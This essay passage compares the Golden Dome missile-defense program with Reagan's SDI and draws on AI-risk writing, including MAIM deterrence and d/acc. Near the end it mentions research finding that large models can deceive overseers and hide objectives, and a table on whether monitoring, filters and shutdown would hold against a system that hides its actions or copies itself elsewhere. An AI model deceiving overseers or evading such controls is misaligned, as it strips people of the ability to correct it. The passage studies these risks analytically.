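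General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who directs Golden Dome, told senators in April that the program would cost about $185 billion through 2035. *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026), his statement, gives no breakdown. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, inferred from the gap that the administration was not building what the order described.

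Guetlein's later announcement partly supports Harrison, and it showed the program's goals narrowing much as SDI's had. On September 17, 2026, he described a first stage that would combine existing weapons and sensors by 2028 to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) called this the first public account of how the Pentagon realistically planned to carry out the order.

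The space-based interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve companies hold agreements worth up to $3.2 billion and must pass four tests, called gates. All twelve had passed the first, which covered design and components, by August 2026. Flight tests start in 2027. An interceptor does not have to work as part of the wider system until the fourth gate. Guetlein says he will decide on production after that, if the interceptors prove affordable.

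Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the program has committed all its money for fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill and only $398 million through ordinary appropriations. Senate appropriators objected in November, offered $9.4 billion in ordinary funds instead, and demanded an independent cost estimate. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the White House has since asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a stopgap budget.

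### What AI would do and where people would decide

In August 2026, Guetlein described the role of AI in remarks reported in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He said its primary use is to combine data from many kinds of military, commercial and allied sensors. The system must then make sense of the data, pick the best weapon for each threat, direct the fire, carry out the defense and assess the damage. All of this, he said, "requires a bunch of artificial intelligence". These tasks cover nearly everything SDI's planners called battle management.

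Guetlein wants operators to choose how much of this work to automate, with a setting that runs "from none to fully automated". In September he added that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, meaning a person approves each action, and can move toward automation as a threat accelerates.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, strongly support Golden Dome but think this description leaves out the most important decision. Someone must have the authority to change the setting, and someone must write rules for which targets the system may attack on its own. An enemy might also learn what causes operators to change the setting. In the contracts awarded so far, they found interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule connecting sensors to weapons and no test of such a rule.

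The peacetime setting makes surprise attacks particularly hard to handle, because they begin while the system is at its most manual. The first stage relies on existing weapons, many of which intercept late enough to leave some time for a decision, but boost-phase interceptors would leave almost none.

Some people outside the program want more autonomy than its officials have endorsed. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the companies building interceptor prototypes, told Defense One (2025) that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise the firing instead of approving each shot. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, argues that command and control must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Neither position is official policy, but the short boost phase favors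 both because it leaves little time for a person to approve each shot.

### The physicists' findings and the supporters' reply

The American Physical Society's study group considered only North Korea, which has far fewer and simpler missiles than Russia or China. It modeled a liquid-fuel missile, the Hwasong-15, and a solid-fuel one, the Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner. Sensors would need about 65 seconds after launch to calculate where to send an interceptor against the Hwasong-15, and about 45 seconds for the Hwasong-18. To protect the whole continental United States, the interceptor would have to reach the Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of the missile's launch, and the Hwasong-18 within about 145 seconds.

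That leaves 195 seconds of flight against the liquid-fuel missile and only 100 against the solid-fuel one. A commander who takes 30 seconds to decide uses almost a third of the shorter time. The study group found that fast interceptors fired from ships or aircraft could not protect cities such as Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched from a well-chosen site, even if no time was spent on the decision to fire. The group acknowledged that better sensors and machine learning might save some time, but nobody had measured how much.

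Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over the launch site, but most of them are somewhere else at any given moment. The study group calculated how many a defender would need, assuming it fired almost automatically:

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed for liquid-fuel missiles | Interceptors needed for solid-fuel missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 400 | At least 1,600 |
| 10 | About 4,000 | About 16,000 |

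A mistake would be serious because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile might fly over China and land there or in Russia. In midcourse, an attacker can hide the warhead in one of several similar balloons, so the defender has to choose among them. The study group expected American defenses to remain weak against realistic attacks for the next 15 years.

Supporters answer that SDI's economics are out of date. Panelists quoted by The Washington Times (2025) estimated that 500 to 1,000 small satellites could both track and intercept missiles, and one of them blamed SDI's failure partly on the cost of launching thousands of satellites. Guetlein told senators that the necessary technology "exists today" and that the difficulty is bringing it together. Supporters also cite the success of Israel's Iron Dome, but it stops shorter-range rockets over an area the size of New Jersey. The Arms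 Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* points out that the United States is 450 times larger, and a U.S. system would also face much faster missiles.

The reply about launch costs is partly right. The study group agreed that commercial launches had become much cheaper, though it was unsure whether a weapon would benefit as much. But cheaper launches do not change the ratio of interceptors to missiles, which matters for Nitze's requirement that defenses cost less to add than the weapons they stop. The Congressional Budget Office's figures work out to about $95 million per interceptor over 20 years. At 400 interceptors for each additional missile, the defender would pay $38 billion to counter one more liquid-fuel missile launched from the same area at the same time. This estimate combines two studies that may have assumed different interceptors, and missiles launched from widely separated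 places would be easier to cover. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the cost would be almost $4 billion, far more than the price of a missile.

### Parnas's six properties in Golden Dome

Parnas's six reasons for distrusting SDI's software do not all apply to Golden Dome with equal force.

His objection about unknown targets has grown stronger. Guetlein testified about decoys, multiple warheads and hypersonic weapons that maneuver in flight. An adversary can also test some countermeasures in secret. The study group thought that balloons for hiding warheads might need only ground tests, which American intelligence could miss.

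Uncertainty about which components would survive is now less of a problem for satellites, because losing a few matters less when there are hundreds. Ground radars are still few and vulnerable. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up would also create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and the large tracking radars could not follow objects inside or behind it.

The whole system still cannot be tested realistically, because safety rules prevent the military from firing test missiles along the paths a real attack would take. Golden Dome's deputy director said in November that its command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but DefenseScoop found few details about the tests.

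Operators would still have little time for repairs. A missile takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston from North Korea. AI might now write a correction in that time, but the operators would have to install it during a battle with little chance to test it.

Faster computers have helped missile defense most in meeting its strict deadlines. They can process far more sensor data than SDI's designers could have planned for, but the attacker still decides how many objects arrive at once. In a large enough attack, the defender may run out of interceptors before computing power.

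Golden Dome has even more changing parts than Parnas expected of SDI. It must connect Patriot, the Army's THAAD system and the Navy's Aegis, each with its own radars and weapons, to new satellites from competing companies. Guetlein made the command network his first priority in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*, whereas SDI's contractors had treated battle management as an addition. In April he promised components that "can operate independently", much as the Eastport group had recommended, but in August he said that the weapons must work seamlessly as "one system". Close integration uses interceptors more efficiently, but it also lets a single fault spread in more ways.

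### Larger programs and longer proofs

AI has most weakened the part of Parnas's argument that depended on the size of the software. AI now writes very large programs, so the amount of code a shield needs is less of an obstacle than it was in 1985.

Long proofs have also become more practical. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Computer-checked proofs can now run to millions of lines, with AI writing much of the text. Programmers can use the same tools to prove that software meets its specification.

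The Office of Technology Assessment had feared that constant revisions to missile defense software would introduce errors faster than programmers could remove them. If AI can produce a new proof after every revision, many of those errors will never reach the finished system. A proof could also have exposed the Patriot's timing fault if somebody had specified that the battery must work after running for 100 hours, but its designers had not expected anyone to run it that long.

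Both kinds of work need a clear statement of what counts as success. Someone who asks AI to translate a program into another language can compare the result with the original, and a mathematician can state a theorem exactly before anyone proves it. Nobody has a comparable description of how an enemy's decoys will look on the day of an attack.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the specification fits the attack and an 80 percent chance that the software meets the specification. If both are necessary and the chances are independent, the software has a 56 percent chance of working. Perfect verification would raise this to 70 percent at most. In practice, nobody knows how likely the specification is to fit the attack, because the enemy chooses the attack and has reason to conceal it.

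AI could improve the specification as well. It could generate thousands of possible countermeasures for engineers to prepare for, and help them respond faster when a rival tests something new. A trained system might also find differences between warheads and decoys that no programmer would think to specify. But it would have to be trained on American tests, simulations and whatever intelligence agencies had observed, and it could misclassify a decoy unlike any in that data. If two balloons look identical to every sensor, better software cannot identify the one holding the warhead.

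In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office found that simulations for the existing ground-based system lagged behind realistic threats in their decoys, debris, jamming and numbers of missiles, and could not support a numerical estimate of the system's effectiveness. AI can run many more simulated battles, but that alone would not make the simulated enemy more realistic.

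## How SDI is used in arguments about AI risk

SDI is rarely discussed in the literature on AI risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works mostly discuss early plans for international control of atomic energy, later treaties and inspections, and deterrence. The few writers who name SDI use it for different purposes. Others reason about defense and stability much as SDI's critics did but never mention the program, so the comparison has to be inferred from their arguments.

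### Bundy on incompetent machines

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, argues that AI is dangerous when it is too stupid, not too clever. He thought that people who see a program beat a champion at Go tend to assume it is clever in other ways, and then trust it with tasks it cannot do. Such mistakes would usually harm individuals, but they could threaten humanity if someone let a machine launch weapons of mass destruction. Bundy gave SDI as an example of how close governments had come to doing this.

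The shield would have had to fire within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve the shot. Bundy, who campaigned against SDI, thought the most likely result was a false alarm that would start a nuclear war. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had caught the errors.

Parnas worried instead that nobody could trust the shield to work when an attack came. Bundy's argument also depends on Soviet commanders mistaking the firing for an attack, because firing at nothing does not by itself kill anyone. Such a mistake is plausible for the weapon Bundy describes, the X-ray laser promoted by Edward Teller, which drew its power from a nuclear explosion in space. It is less plausible for the small homing rockets that SDIO later planned to deploy first.

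Bundy wrongly expected AI systems to remain narrow for the foreseeable future. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. His point about misplaced trust still holds, since a model that performs well in many fields can fail in a situation where nobody has tested it. He wanted designers to build systems that recognize their limits and ask for help, but a weapon that must fire within seconds leaves no time for that.

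### Whether advanced AI could build the shield

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could produce the shield Reagan wanted. He used the term AGI broadly enough to include AI far beyond human ability. A national missile defense depends on thousands of pieces of hardware and software working together in an event that nobody can rehearse, he argued, so even AGI could not reliably estimate the defense's chance of success.

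Fearon added that even a perfect Golden Dome would stop only missiles. A rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the United States or send them into American ports by underwater drone. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) mention SDI once, as a goal that would make intercontinental missiles less useful if achieved. The mention is part of their warning that AI could make weapons obsolete long before their planned retirement. Between 1994 and 2016, for example, scientists' accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, they would not have matched what the AI system AlphaFold achieved a few years later until the 2070s.

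Generous and colleagues expect large-scale AI searches to be most useful where people can easily check the answers. Biologists can check a predicted protein structure by measuring the real one, but nobody can test a missile shield in an actual nuclear war.

A rival may react to a shield that does not work, or does not yet exist. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. SDI supports his argument, since Gorbachev's advisers warned him about defenses that nobody had built.

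### The case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a much broader case for defense in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thought that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but that AI is different enough to require unusual care. He proposed speeding up technologies that favor defenders, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, and called this defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

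Buterin was also concerned about who would control the defenses, because people who can protect themselves depend less on a powerful authority that might abuse its position. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) summarized the idea as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". SDI fits this description poorly because one government would have owned and operated the shield, whereas an air filter protects whoever installs it and gives them no power over their neighbors.

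Buterin did not think defense would be enough either. In 2025 he also supported making developers and users of AI legally liable for harm. If liability proved too weak, he favored a way to cut the world's available computing power for a year or two in an emergency.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, cite SDI to argue against the idea that wide access to AI would favor defenders. They write that the program failed to produce an impermeable defense despite heavy investment. This is weak evidence about AI, because stopping a missile has little in common with repairing a web server. Their better evidence is that a new pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure, and that operators of power and water systems sometimes leave software unpatched for years or even decades.

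### Why both rivals may prefer to attack

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, argues against relying mainly on defensive technology. It does not name SDI but cites anti-ballistic missiles as defensive weapons that can be very destabilizing. It mainly argues that no technology has a single offense-defense balance, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom and for what.

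The essay measures the balance by comparing the cost of a successful attack with the cost of stopping it. In its example, Countryland must spend $3 on attack for every $1 that its rival, Nationplace, spends on defense, while Nationplace must spend only $1 on attack for every $6 that Countryland spends on defense. Multiplying the two attack-to-defense ratios gives 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2.

A result below 1 means that both countries get more for their money by attacking:

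- Countryland needs $3 to overcome $1 of Nationplace's defenses, but $6 to stop $1 of its attacking forces.
- Nationplace can stop $3 of attacking forces with $1 of defense, but it can overcome $6 of defenses with $1 of attack.

Each country's money is therefore twice as effective when spent on attack as on defense, even though Nationplace is well protected. This difference in cost gives each side a reason to fear that the other will attack first, though it does not by itself make a war worth starting.

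In the essay, Countryland then builds a wall that changes the 1:6 ratio to 1:1. This raises the product to 3:1, and both countries now prefer defense. A shield against nuclear missiles can have the opposite effect, because it blocks retaliation and so makes attacking less dangerous for its owner.

Suppose Countryland builds a shield instead of a wall. The shield doubles the cost of attacking Countryland, which changes 1:6 to 1:3. It also cuts the cost of Countryland's own attack from $3 to $1, which changes 3:1 to 1:1. The product falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so both countries have more reason to attack. These figures are invented, but they show how a defense can reduce crisis stability even when it works as its builders intended.

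Even the wall would inadvertently increase the risk of a biological attack on Countryland. A third country, Stateground, has biological weapons but has never used them against Countryland for fear of infecting its own people. The wall would keep the disease on Countryland's side of the border, making an attack safer for Stateground.

### Software patches and vaccines

People who defend software face real attacks every day and can learn from them, an advantage SDI's engineers lacked. Some researchers run deliberately vulnerable decoy servers to study how attackers behave.

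Developers can also repair a flaw after someone finds it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient than the systems that run critical infrastructure. Attackers may still learn of a flaw before everyone has installed the fix. But a website owner who installs it too late can usually rebuild the site, whereas nobody can undo a nuclear strike on a city.

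AI may still favor attackers for some time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) repeats a common argument that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and patch them all. Ferguson notes that Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to the model. This resembles defensive acceleration, though Ferguson suspects that it also served to intimidate Anthropic's competitors.

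The ability to find flaws in everyone's software might weaken other countries' deterrents, even though patching a flaw does not. A country that repaired its own networks but kept secret the flaws it found in its rivals' would be in a similar position to a country with a missile shield. Ferguson thinks China could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and might act first, perhaps by taking control of the Taiwan Strait.

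Vaccines are a better example of defense without a strategic downside. They cannot stop nuclear retaliation, and researchers can test them in trials and ordinary outbreaks, although not against a pathogen that nobody has made yet. The Stateground example suggests one exception, since a government that secretly vaccinated its own population could use a biological weapon at less risk to itself. Sharing the vaccine widely would remove that advantage.

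A shield against nuclear retaliation gets no such practice, and it threatens the deterrent of any rival that relies on missiles.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that depends on keeping rivals vulnerable. They argue that a country that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, endangers everyone if it loses control of the system. If the country keeps control, it may soon have weapons its rivals cannot resist, possibly including a missile defense that blocks their retaliation. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start.

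The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the project was doing, and hackers or insiders might quietly corrupt its training. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centers' cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this arrangement to the ABM Treaty, under which each superpower left itself open to the other's missiles. They want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, so that each side stays vulnerable to sabotage.

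In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the plan does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks had suggested that rivals should intervene when AI systems begin doing AI research without people. MIRI thought this would be too late, and that progress would be too gradual for anyone to tell when that point had been reached.

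MIRI also expected sabotage to delay a project but not stop it, because developers can restore a saved copy of the model. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI preferred to set limits earlier, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubted that rivals could see each other's progress clearly enough for deterrence to work. American officials might think that chips meant for a national cloud service were part of a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than its American competitors. Arnold feared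 that each side would attack early because it expected the other to do so, which is the same kind of crisis that SDI's critics had feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expected fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also thought that vague limits could deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

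They also rejected comparisons with nuclear deterrence that assume MAIM depends on retaliation, since it works by stopping a project before it succeeds. This answers the objection that a saboteur might be hard to identify, but it strengthens Arnold's objection. A country that must stop a project in time has a reason to act while it is still unsure, rather than wait for better information as it could if it relied on retaliating after an attack.

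Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had argued that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage would give it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that protecting a project against sabotage would at least slow it down. The losses are also not quite equal, because a government that stops voluntarily keeps its data centers and can use them for something else.

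The Soviet response to SDI supports the premise of MAIM more than its method, sabotage. Moscow treated an end to mutual vulnerability as a serious threat, but it responded with negotiations, plans for cheap countermeasures and an anti-satellite weapon, not with attacks on American laboratories. It could wait because a shield would take years to deploy and its satellites would be visible. If superintelligence could follow within months of a secret breakthrough, a rival might have no time to develop a countermeasure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a closer precedent for sabotage from the early 1960s, when American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program.

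Gorbachev's demand at Reykjavik is more useful as a precedent for where to set limits. He wanted to keep SDI's space-based components in the laboratory, which would have ruled out tests in space that other countries could observe. MIRI's proposal doesn't mention SDI but follows similar logic, since a chip factory is easier to monitor than an algorithm.

Hatz gives several reasons for caution about nuclear comparisons in general. AI has many civilian uses, private companies develop most of it, and software is harder to track than uranium. Governments also do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz still finds such comparisons useful as warnings and for working out how AI differs. SDI can serve both purposes, but one case cannot show how often attempts at a technological defense fail.

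### The technical-fix charge

Critics of SDI called it a technical fix, and Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar charge about AI safety. They distinguish "tame" problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, where each attempted solution can create new problems. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is tame, while getting governments to cooperate against the spread of dangerous systems is wicked. The Course Correct essay likewise attributes peace to statecraft more than to innovation.

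The charge also applies to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose researchers could make a superintelligent system obey its owner perfectly. Rival governments would worry less about accidents, but they might worry more about the owner, who could use the system against them with confidence. A perfect missile shield would have caused a similar fear.

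This is a good argument against expecting alignment to make an AI race safe, but not against alignment research, because a government must be able to control its AI to keep a promise about what the AI will do.

Technical work can also make promises easier to check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data center and report only whether it complied with an agreement, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Hatz describes a study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying a nuclear treaty if governments prepared early and inspectors concentrated on chips. Weinberg had similarly wanted missile defenses to make disarmament safer rather than replace it.

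Governments would still have to let the inspectors in, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them. MIRI considers this circular, because a country would need some of the information from inspections to know when to make the threat.

### Safeguards that must work the first time

SDI's designers could not test the shield realistically, and a failure in war might have been impossible to correct. Some AI safeguards avoid both problems for most of their work, while others share them:

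| Safeguard | What people can test | What they may learn only in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block harmful requests | Users' daily attempts to get past them | Whether one missed request leads to a catastrophe |
| Monitoring of AI systems | Staged attempts at misbehavior | Whether a more capable system can hide its actions |
| Emergency shutdown | Drills with current systems | Whether it works on a system that has copied itself elsewhere |
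| Control of fully automated AI research | Early, slower stages | Whether control lasts through later stages |
| Sabotage under MAIM | Exercises on similar equipment | Whether it stops a rival's actual project |

Filters are the least like SDI. If a filter fails once in 10,000 attempts and there are a million attempts a day, it fails about 100 times a day, and its developers can learn from every failure they notice. Most of those failures do little harm, although a single one could be disastrous if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

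Control of fully automated research is the closest parallel to SDI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can run repeated large-scale tests of its later stages without risking disaster, and that there may be only one chance to get it right. Earlier stages provide some evidence, but later systems may behave in new ways. Developers would therefore struggle to meet Parnas's standard of knowing, before a system is needed, that they can trust it.

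Testing an AI system also involves a difficulty that SDI did not have. Generous and colleagues cite research showing that large models can deceive their overseers and hide their objectives. SDI's engineers did not know what Soviet decoys would look like, but they did not have to guard against deception by their own interceptors.

People have sometimes had good reason to trust a calculation about something they could not safely test. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, some scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead after calculations suggested the real risk was lower. Those scientists could rely on well-understood physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a system will behave after many rounds of redesigning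 itself.

A missile shield must work on the day the enemy attacks, but a company or government can postpone fully automated research until it has better evidence that it can keep control. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments afraid of falling behind would instead accept a risk of 10 percent or more. How long a company or government can wait therefore depends partly on whether its rivals will wait too.
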